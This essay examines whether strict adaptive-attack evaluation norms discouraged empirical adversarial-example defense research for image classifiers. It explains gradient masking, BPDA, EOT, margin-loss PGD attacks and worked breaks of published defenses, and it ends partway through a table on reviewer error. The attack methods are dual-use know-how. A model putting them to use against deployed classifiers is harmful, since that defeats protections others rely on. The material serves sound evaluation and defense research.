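# Whether strict evaluation norms discouraged empirical adversarial defense research

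## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have worked on defenses for more than a decade, mostly for image classifiers, but most published defenses failed once someone designed an attack specifically to break them. From about 2018 the field came to adopt the adaptive-attack standard, the expectation that anyone who proposes a defense first tries hard to break it, using full knowledge of how it works.

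Some researchers think strict evaluation norms discouraged work on new empirical defenses, meaning defenses whose only support is that the attacks tried against them failed. In their view, people moved instead to variants of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it, and to certified defenses, which come with a proof.

The claim has a strong form, that new empirical defenses became nearly unpublishable, and a weak form, that poor defenses get less attention than they used to. Most people would count the second outcome as a success. Bell (2024) states the weak form in a doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, writing that the high bar has "greatly reduced the number of low quality defenses which gain attention". Bell makes the remark in passing and gives no count. The remark also concerns attention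 rather than publication, and a published paper may get no attention.

No named author appears to have explicitly defended the strong form of the claim in print. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They argue that a run of broken defenses made the community skeptical, and that this skepticism "raised the bar for publication" until a defense had to be almost perfect. They write that reviewers often suspect inadequate testing even without evidence of it. Authors cannot run enough new experiments in the short review window, so reviewers reject the paper, and authors are left with little reason to improve defenses. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues more cautiously that defenses across AI security face a stricter test than attacks do, and so "may appear less publishable" even when the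 technical work is sound.

### What the attacker may do

A precise definition of an adversarial example has to limit how much the input may be altered. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, defines an adversarial example as an altered version x′ of a natural input x that the model misclassifies and that satisfies D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation bound. For images, the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker may then alter every pixel, as long as no value changes by more than ε.

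A common bound for small color photographs is ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each color value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the bound allows each value to rise or fall by up to 8, about 3 percent of the full range. People rarely notice a change of that size.

Researchers don't expect real attackers to keep to such a rule. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call this family of bounds "highly limited" but defend it as a useful exercise, because a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

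The bound is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, is allowed to change, and wants to achieve. The attacker may be content with any wrong answer or may need a particular one, as when a malware writer wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the model and the defense in full, while a black-box attacker does not know the model's inner workings and may only be able to submit a limited number of inputs and read the answers. The guidelines tell authors to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which allows the key to stay secret but requires the system to be secure even if the enemy knows its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also argues for stating a threat model because, without one, no experiment can properly contradict the claim that a defense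 works.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defenses, made an early objection to the white-box assumption. It raised the possibility that no defense can meet the requirement when the attacker knows everything and the defender knows nothing about the attacker.

An adaptive attack uses white-box knowledge of a defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defined it as an attack built after the defense is complete, by someone who exploits that knowledge and is limited only by the threat model. They called attempting such an attack "a necessary component of any defense proposal". If the designers then repair the defense, they repeat the process on the repaired version. The paper compared the final attack to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers hold back until a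 model is finished.

Evaluations need to be strict because of a defect called gradient masking. Most white-box attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the model's error fastest. A defense can make the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or flattening the model's outputs, without removing the adversarial examples. Standard attacks then fail, and the defense looks strong.

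### Why a failed attack proves so little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. For a model f and n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, it is

R = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with D(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε.

Researchers cannot test every allowed change to an image, so they approximate. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. At ε = 8/255, most of those numbers can take 17 values, which makes too many combinations to try.

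An attack turns each xᵢ into one allowed candidate, a(xᵢ). Let A be the model's accuracy on these candidates. If the model classifies an input correctly under every allowed perturbation, it also classifies a(xᵢ) correctly, so A is an upper bound on robust accuracy (R ≤ A). When the attack fails on an image, it shows only that this one candidate did not fool the model.

Several attacks together can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than any of them alone. Suppose two attacks each fool 40 images out of 100, so accuracy is 60 percent under either. If no image is fooled by both, robust accuracy is at most 20 percent. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best against it.

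A good upper bound on robust accuracy sometimes takes no skill to find. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives an example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey of 0.5. There are ten digits, so the model will be right about one time in ten, and no defense can have a robust accuracy much above 10 percent at that ε.

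A certificate works from the other side. The procedure looks at an input and either proves that no perturbation within ε changes the output, or gives up. Let C be the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the procedure finds a proof. All of these count toward R. Some inputs on which the procedure gave up may be robust as well, which makes C a lower bound:

C ≤ R ≤ A.

Randomized smoothing, a certified method that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, gives a lower bound that holds only at a stated level of confidence.

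An empirical defense has an A but no C. Further work on attacks can lower A, and the evaluation doesn't show how low it could go. A recent case shows how large the drop can be. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that combines predictions from several layers of a network that sees the image at several noisy resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense from the official code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. They began with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that people run without tuning. They then adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) to the defense piece by piece. PGD takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back inside the bound after each one.

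| Attack on the defended model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| + examples made on a copy without the step that masks gradients | 32.6% |
| + averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% |
| + further tuning, including another loss function | 11.3% |
| Best of this attack and a second adaptive one | 10.9% |

These are means over ten runs, with standard deviations of two to three points. The defense was the same in every row. AutoAttack's 61.8 percent was a valid upper bound on R but should not be read as an estimate of it. Even 10.9 percent is only an upper bound, the lowest that anyone in the study reached.

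An upper bound is valid only if the attack stays within the threat model. In an earlier version of the same evaluation, a bug let the perturbations grow to ten times the allowed size, so the results did not measure robustness under the threat model the defense had claimed. Fort, who created the defense, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script evaluates them. Strict evaluations also need checking, because errors in them can make a defense look weaker than it is.

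### Which defenses survived

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) sorts empirical defenses into robust training, which includes adversarial training; detectors that reject manipulated inputs; and purification methods that try to clean an input before the model classifies it. According to the same paper, certified defenses often require too much computing power to be practical.

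Almost all of these different defenses have failed under adaptive attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues write that empirical defenses other than those based on adversarial training "all end up broken without exception". The approaches that remain also have problems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, does not transfer between threat models, and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that randomized smoothing typically certifies perturbations smaller than the ones people already fail to notice. These limitations give the field reason to ask whether it closed off other approaches too early.

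### Four questions

The strong form of the claim combines four questions: whether anyone enforced the standard, whether it kept papers from being published, whether it caused the move to adversarial training and certification, and whether good ideas were lost. These questions can have different answers. Bell's weak form requires only some enforcement and some effect on which defenses people notice.

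Sources from 2020 appear to disagree about whether adaptive evaluation was enforced. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020), which proposed a defense, called adaptive evaluation "a mandatory step prior to the publication" of a new one. The same year, Carlini wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that authors struggle to find time for strong attacks "when no one requires them". Both can be right if reviewers insisted on some adaptive attack but couldn't tell a strong one from a weak one. Carlini and three colleagues had just broken thirteen defenses for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and ten of those defenses had already been tested by their own authors with an adaptive attack. So it matters whether "enforced" means that papers reported an adaptive attack or that the attack was strong.

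Whether strict evaluation norms kept papers out depends on what one counts. Researchers certainly kept writing them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark built from published defenses, began with an automated search that found 1,652 papers potentially about defending against adversarial examples. That figure does not show how many papers a conference accepted. Acceptance rates would not settle the matter either, because the mechanism that Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues describe could work before submission, if researchers who expect rejection never start a paper.

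Much of the dispute depends on the difference between demanding that a defense be robust under every threat model and demanding that it face a serious adaptive attack under the threat model its paper chose. In the same 2020 post, Carlini, one of the standard's main proponents, complained that good papers with restricted threat models "never get accepted at conferences" because reviewers want a defense that works against everything. His complaint is about the first demand, so it supports the strong form of the claim less than it seems to. He says the defender may set a realistic and narrow threat model but may not choose the attack. Reviewers could drop the first demand and keep the second, so a paper rejected for being too narrow is weak evidence against the adaptive-attack standard.

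Causation is even harder to establish, because the rival explanations predict much the same papers. *AutoAdvExBench* found dozens of variants of adversarial training that differ only in training details. Pressure from reviewers would produce that pattern, but so would the fact that adversarial training kept working when other methods broke. Researchers could also have turned to certification without ever having a paper rejected. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), for example, recommends it as a way out of the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders. Strict evaluation also became the norm at the same time as researchers discovered that defenses fail strict tests. Blaming the norm therefore requires showing that, without it, researchers who knew about those failures would have kept working on new empirical defenses.

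Researchers do sometimes wrongly dismiss good ideas. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues point out that adversarial training and a later, faster version of it both revived ideas that others had tried and incorrectly abandoned. They also think the multi-resolution idea behind the defense they broke has uses outside worst-case robustness, in interpreting models and generating images. But a method whose robust accuracy turns out to be 11 percent instead of 62 is little loss as a defense. The loss would be real if reviewers had rejected a method that later held up under adaptive attack, or one that would have stopped a weaker attacker who matters in practice.

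## What an adaptive-attack evaluation requires

Showing that the best published attacks fail against a new defense proves little about its security. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explains why with a deliberately bad cipher. Rot-13 encrypts a message by moving every letter forward thirteen places in the alphabet, and anyone can read it by moving the letters back. If the designer changes the shift to fourteen places, the old attack produces gibberish, but the new cipher is no safer, because an attacker can move the letters back fourteen places instead.

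Carlini wrote that by 2018 there were more than 200 papers on defenses, and that well over half of those defenses already stopped attackers limited to existing methods. Another defense of that kind would add nothing. The adaptive-attack standard therefore requires designers to attack their own defense as someone who had read their paper would.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry, is partly a tutorial. For each of the thirteen defenses they broke, they wrote down what they suspected and what they tried, including the attempts that failed. Their attack on a 2019 defense by Verma and Swami is short enough to follow in full.

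Verma and Swami gave each image class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trained a separate network to predict each digit. The defense picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string. An attacker who flips a few digits should fail, because the string should still be closest to the correct class's codeword.

The evaluation starts once the design is final, when the attacker gets the architecture, the trained weights and preferably the code. Under the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, designers may keep something secret only if they can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. For example, a defense may hide the new random numbers it draws for each prediction, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the defense adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker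 can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The evaluation next needs a threat model with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Verma and Swami, for example, claimed 57 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255. Attackers must also keep to the threat model. If a defense is claimed to be robust to changes of a certain size in ℓ2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance), defeating it with changes measured in ℓ∞ reveals something useful about it, but Carlini and colleagues would not count that as a break. The threat model must not limit the attacker's computing time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defense does not become more robust because an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

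The attackers then need a hypothesis about why ordinary attacks fail. Tramèr and colleagues drew theirs from a graph in Verma and Swami's paper that showed accuracy of nearly 40 percent at ε = 0.5. A perturbation of that size can turn any image entirely grey, so no model should do much better than guessing. Verma and Swami had taken the same graph as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy dropped quickly as ε grew.

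The cause of the odd result was in the code. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, and the attack took another when computing its loss. In exact arithmetic, these extra steps have no effect, but in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic they made the gradients unstable, so the attacks had no reliable direction to follow.

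With the cause in hand, the attackers could build a better loss, meaning the number that the attack tries to push up. Most attacks start with cross-entropy, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and switched to a margin loss. It uses the logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities. For logits z and true class y, a simple version is

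L(x′) = (largest zᵢ(x′) among the wrong classes i) − z_y(x′).

This loss is negative while the model is right and crosses zero exactly when a wrong class overtakes the correct one. They maximized it with PGD, which repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ))).

Here ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size, and Proj returns every pixel to the allowed range. Accuracy fell below 20 percent.

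Then they revised the attack to target each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starting points for each. They kept any adversarial example found along the way, even if later steps lost it. The revised attack reduced accuracy to under 5 percent, compared with the 57 percent that Verma and Swami had reported.

None of this took a new technique. After all thirteen cases, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for proper evaluation already existed and that the problem was how people used them. Meeting the standard takes persistence and some skill at debugging.

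### Losses that mislead the attacker

Choosing the loss is where honest evaluations most easily go wrong. The problem was already visible in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked detectors of adversarial examples. An attack on a detector has to do two things at once, because the altered image must fool the classifier and also look natural to the detector. Their basic attack minimizes

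‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where the first term keeps the change small and ℓ(x′) falls as the attack gets closer to success. The constant c balances the two. If c is too small, the attack leaves the label unchanged; if it is too large, the attack makes clumsy, conspicuous changes.

Against several detectors, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class in addition to the ten real ones, which let them attack the classifier and detector as one network. This approach failed on a detector by Feinman and colleagues, which runs the network about thirty times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and rejects images on which the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60 percent of the adversarial examples. It measured variation in the model's probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of the attack's constant c worked. Carlini and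 Wagner then evaded the detector with a different loss function. If they had been defending the detector, they could have stopped after the first attempt and truthfully reported that it had resisted an adaptive attack.

A loss can also be easy to optimize but represent the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one of the thirteen defenses they studied, by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, to withstand their attacks, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The defense used an ordinary classifier to pick a class and had one adversarially trained detector per class. Only the detector for the chosen class decided whether to accept the image.

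The designers' own adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong classes. Most of those detectors did not affect the outcome, so the attack wasted part of its small perturbation budget on them. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and raised only that class's detector score. This lowered robust accuracy from 30 to 11 percent, with the detectors set to wrongly reject 5 percent of natural images.

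### Gradient masking and its remedies

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, sorts the gradient masking they found into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because a step in the defense has no usable slope or because of numerical problems like those caused by Verma and Swami's logarithms. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink toward zero or grow extremely large over a very long computation.

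Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defense by Buckman and colleagues, shattered its gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't show a gradient-based attack which way to change the pixel.

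The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A neural network computes its output in a forward pass, from the first layer to the last, and software computes the gradient in a backward pass through the same layers. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the attack still uses the defense's real output, but in the backward pass it replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp.

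The substitution is even simpler when a defense tries to clean the image before classifying it. A cleaning step g should return nearly the same image, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat its slope as 1:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(x), evaluated at the cleaned image g(x).

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples. On a model with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0 percent at ε = 0.031, where the designers' own attack had left 50 percent.

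Random defenses call for a different remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). Xie and colleagues had proposed resizing each image to a random size and padding it with a random border before classification. A gradient for one size and border says little about the next. EOT averages the gradient over many random draws t₁, …, tₙ:

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) × the sum of ∇f(tᵢ(x)) over the n draws.

The attack then looks for a change that works on average over the defense's random choices. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack left the defense with 32.8 percent accuracy. With EOT, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced that accuracy to 0.0 percent, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. The averaging need not take much computation. Ten draws per step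 gave them useful gradients against another random defense, which switches off neurons as it classifies an image.

For gradients that vanish or explode, they used a change of variables that lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the long computation.

An attack that uses BPDA or EOT can still be weak, so readers have to check how well a paper applied these methods. ME-Net, a 2019 defense among the thirteen, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers used BPDA and restarted their attack many times, but they did not average the gradient over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 draws at each step, the accuracy of the version without adversarial training fell from 35 to 15 percent. The original evaluation of another defense used EOT but failed to break the defense because it paired EOT with the wrong loss.

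Masking often leaves traces that a reader can spot without running anything. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so it is suspicious when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. In Buckman and colleagues' results, adversarial examples borrowed from another model had cut accuracy to 67 percent, while their white-box attack had left it at 80. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list four more warning signs:

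- a single large step along the gradient works better than many small ones;
- random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed;
- a larger ε does not help the attacker;
- the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

An attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image is surely broken, since the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.

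### Scoring each image by its worst case

After running several attacks, evaluators have to combine the results. Suppose attack A fools the model on images 1 and 2 out of four, and attack B fools it on image 3.

| Image | Under attack A | Under attack B | Under the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 2 | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 3 | correct | fooled | fooled |
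| 4 | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Only image 4 survives both attacks, so the worst-case accuracy over the four images is 25 percent. A paper that reports accuracy separately for each attack would show 50 and 75 percent, and a reader might mistake 50 for the worst case.

The worst-case score is the fraction of images that the model still classifies correctly after every attack. The misleading score is calculated by measuring the model's accuracy under each attack separately and taking the lowest result. The worst-case score can never be higher than the misleading score.

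Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the best single attack often comes close to the per-image figure, so the gap in this example is larger than usual. They still recommend per-image scoring, partly because it settles comparisons in which one defense does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

Randomized models need extra care. Tramèr and colleagues studied one that, by chance, misclassified 5 to 10 percent of unaltered images each time they ran it. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the model misclassified it. The researchers counted this as a real weakness, but they also searched for adversarial examples that worked reliably, because a chance error shows little about how the model responds to a deliberate change.

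### How much is enough

The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues tell designers to ask what attacks could possibly defeat the defense, and then to show that all of them fail. Nobody can list every such attack, so an evaluator has to decide when to stop.

Several checks help with that decision. The evaluator can double the number of steps and see whether the attack improves. The attack should also succeed easily on a copy of the model with the defense removed, and if it doesn't, it probably has a bug. If the defense is randomized, the evaluator can first fix the randomness at a single value, make sure the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

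Carlini and colleagues compiled a long list of such checks but called them "neither necessary nor sufficient". They warned that a useless defense could satisfy every check, and that some of the strongest defenses of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not satisfy them all. They asked readers not to use the list mechanically to decide whether an evaluation was good enough.

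The attack on Yin and colleagues' detectors shows when it is reasonable to stop. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 11 percent for one version of the defense and 37 percent for another, and explained why they doubted anyone could go much lower. The defense was simple and showed no sign of masking, and their attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and restarting ten times gained only one more percentage point.

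These are good reasons, but they rest on judgment, and another expert could have asked for more. This partly supports the complaint by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues about reviewers who suspect inadequate testing without evidence of it. The standard sets no clear point at which a designer has tested enough, so a reviewer can nearly always name one more attack to try. We can't tell from the guidelines how often reviewers do this.

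### The studies that made the standard

Four publications between 2017 and 2020 turned adaptive evaluation from a specialist's habit into an expectation. In the earliest, Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. They considered three attackers: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything, and one who knew the method but had neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

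Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know they existed. A detector by Metzen and colleagues had caught 99 percent of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81 percent, and it wrongly flagged 28 percent of natural images.

The attacker with full knowledge of the defense defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added only a little, and the other two helped only on simple images. Grosse and colleagues' detector caught 98.5 percent of the adversarial examples from the attacker who didn't know about it. The fully informed attacker evaded it every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected model.

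Carlini and Wagner also found that a defense based on a real statistical pattern can be useless. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial versions of handwritten digits differed measurably from natural ones. The difference came from the border of the image, where natural digits are almost always blank and ordinary attacks leave faint marks. It disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border.

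The 2017 study included an uninformed attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. Others then cited the study as a reason to test against such an attacker, and in the 2019 guidelines Carlini and colleagues asked them to stop.

In the second study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner started with the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two with proofs and one claimed to be robust only against black-box attacks, which left nine.

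| Defense | Images and bound | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
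| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The ℓ2 figures are averages per pixel. The first seven defenses in the table relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of them completely and Defense-GAN partly. Where designers also combined a method with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the method alone. Including local intrinsic dimensionality is slightly unfair, because its designers told the attackers they had never meant it as a defense.

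The two surviving defenses both used adversarial training. One of them, cascade adversarial training, claimed only 16 percent accuracy at ε = 0.015, and its designers had tested it with a strong attack, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did not dispute the claim. A defense can meet the standard with low accuracy if the reported figure is believable, though a conference might not want the paper.

Carlini and eight colleagues followed with the guidelines in February 2019. Some of them had built defenses themselves. Ian Goodfellow had helped design thermometer encoding, which the ICLR study had just broken, and Aleksander Mądry had led the work on adversarial training, which had survived. It would therefore be hard to argue that attackers imposed the standard on defenders. The group also estimated that only one paper re-examined existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, so most defenses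 had been tested only by their designers.

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses evaluated with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in the 2017 study to a third in the 2018 study, and to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost all had come with an adaptive attack, but all thirteen did worse under the new attacks than their designers had claimed. The designers of twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

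The most mundane failure was an ensemble by Pang and colleagues, a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers. The paper claimed 48.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. It listed several attacks, but three of them were nearly the same, and each ran for only ten steps of size ε/10. An attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the allowed range in ten such steps only if it never changes direction.

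Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26 percent. It then fell to 20 percent with 50 steps, 10 percent with 250 steps, and 7 percent with three repetitions. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image the model already misclassifies and works back toward the original. A few runs of this attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent. The defense's designers had stopped their attacks too early, and there was no hidden trick to uncover.

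Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result is not a failure rate for defenses in general. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that held up. The two earlier studies are closer to full counts, one covering the earliest detector papers and the other covering defenses at a single conference. Together, the studies are strong evidence that designers' own tests were unreliable in those years, but they can't show what share of all defenses would have failed.

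The 2020 attacks also did not reduce every defense's accuracy to zero. A method that blends each image with others before classifying it fell from about 57 percent to 43.9 percent, roughly the accuracy of the underlying adversarially trained model alone. Some defenses combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was reported to reach 80 percent but fell to 30 percent, well below the 47 percent of plain adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained that the model had trained against a weak attack and so had never learned to resist a strong one. ME-Net showed the same pattern in the 2020 study.

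Tramèr and colleagues wrote that they did not wish to claim that the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever", and that some versions might well improve robustness. Anyone claiming such an improvement would need a strong adaptive evaluation to support it.

ME-Net gave them a reason for that caution. They removed its random deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the underlying network, expecting its accuracy to collapse. The network had been trained only on images with missing and reconstructed pixels, never on adversarial examples. Yet they could not get its accuracy below 10 percent at ε = 8/255, which they called "quite remarkable" for a network trained in the standard way. ME-Net's designers had suspected that training on damaged images gives a network somewhat more robust features, and this result gave that idea some support, even though the attack broke their defense.

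## Whether defense papers became hard to publish

An author who tests a new defense thoroughly will usually find that it doesn't work, and then has nothing to publish. In his 2020 post about the thirteen broken defenses, Carlini wrote that someone who has spent six months building a defense has no reason to try seriously to break it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. He didn't think anyone planned a bad evaluation. Strong attacks take time, authors have little of it, and a successful attack leaves them worse off.

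The author can't easily turn the break into an attack paper either. *AutoAdvExBench* notes that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defense as a contribution, so published attack papers look for failures that many defenses share and have broken eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen, but its first reviews at NeurIPS 2020 were still mixed, partly because reviewers had doubts about how the defenses were chosen. The conference accepted the paper after several rounds of discussion.

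These incentives could affect a whole field. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas for new defenses, and five of them would hold up. If every author runs a strong adaptive attack, five projects produce papers and the other 95 end without one. If every author runs a weak attack that exposes only 50 of the 95 bad ideas, conferences receive 50 defenses, of which five work.

A researcher deciding whether to start such a project has a 5 percent chance of getting a paper under strict testing and a 50 percent chance under lax testing. Strict testing would put many people off before anyone knew which five ideas were good. This is probably the best argument for the strong form of the claim, because even if reviewers made no mistakes, the field could lose some sound defenses that nobody tried to build.

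But the example also gives authors a reason to attack their own work weakly. If reviewers can recognize a weak attack, authors would probably move to other topics, and if reviewers can't, authors would probably stay and submit defenses they have barely tested. Carlini saw the second outcome in 2020, when he complained that leading conferences accepted too many broken defenses. Most of the thirteen defenses had come with an adaptive attack that was too weak.

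### Why a defense has more to prove

Zhang argues that the two kinds of paper face unequal standards because they make different kinds of claim. In symbols, for a threat model T that allows a set of attacks, the claims are:

- attack paper: *some* attack a in T reduces the model's accuracy below r;
- defense paper: *every* attack a in T leaves the model's accuracy at r or above.

One example proves the first claim. No number of examples proves the second, and a single new attack can refute it years after publication.

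Zhang adds several disadvantages that come more from custom. An attack may succeed against one version of one model in favorable conditions, while reviewers expect a defense to work on many models and datasets without making the system slower or less accurate. Zhang gives the example of federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct the data from the updates participants send, but they do best when each update comes from a single training example. A defense also has to work in more realistic settings.

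Novelty is also easier to achieve in attack papers. Each newly released model gives attackers another target, and showing one new way for it to fail is often enough for a paper. Defenses can conflict with one another, so a designer may also have to show that a method that improves robustness does not weaken privacy.

Reviewers could relax some of these demands without giving up the adaptive-attack standard, for example by accepting a defense that was tested on one dataset or that slows the model down. They couldn't do much about the fact that an attacker needs only some attack to work while a defense must withstand every attack, because a claim of security has to hold whichever attack is chosen. Zhang's argument is therefore only partly about strict evaluation norms. It also rests on remarks in survey papers and general reasoning about incentives, and it includes no data on reviews or rejections.

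Zhang considers the opposing view that a field should study attacks before it builds defenses, since early defenses may be weak or misleading. Zhang accepts this for new areas but doubts that it still applies to adversarial examples, where researchers have spent years finding and classifying attacks. This reply is reasonable, but knowing many attacks does not by itself make a working defense possible. Good defenses may be scarce more because the problem is hard than because researchers have too little incentive to solve it.

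### A shortage of qualified reviewers

In his 2020 post, Carlini estimated that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between 50 and 100 defense papers. Few reviewers had experience with adversarial evaluation, and checking someone else's evaluation is harder than doing one's own. He concluded that a few weak defenses would be accepted by luck, because none of their reviewers could spot the flaws.

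A small calculation shows how easily a conference can accept broken defenses. Suppose it receives 75 defenses, all of them broken, and assigns three reviewers to each. It rejects a paper if any reviewer notices the flaw and accepts it otherwise. If each reviewer independently misses the flaw with probability m, the conference accepts 75 × m³ papers on average. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured m.

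| Chance that one reviewer misses the flaw | Chance that all three miss it | Expected acceptances out of 75 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 4.8 | over 99% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 16.2 | nearly 100% |

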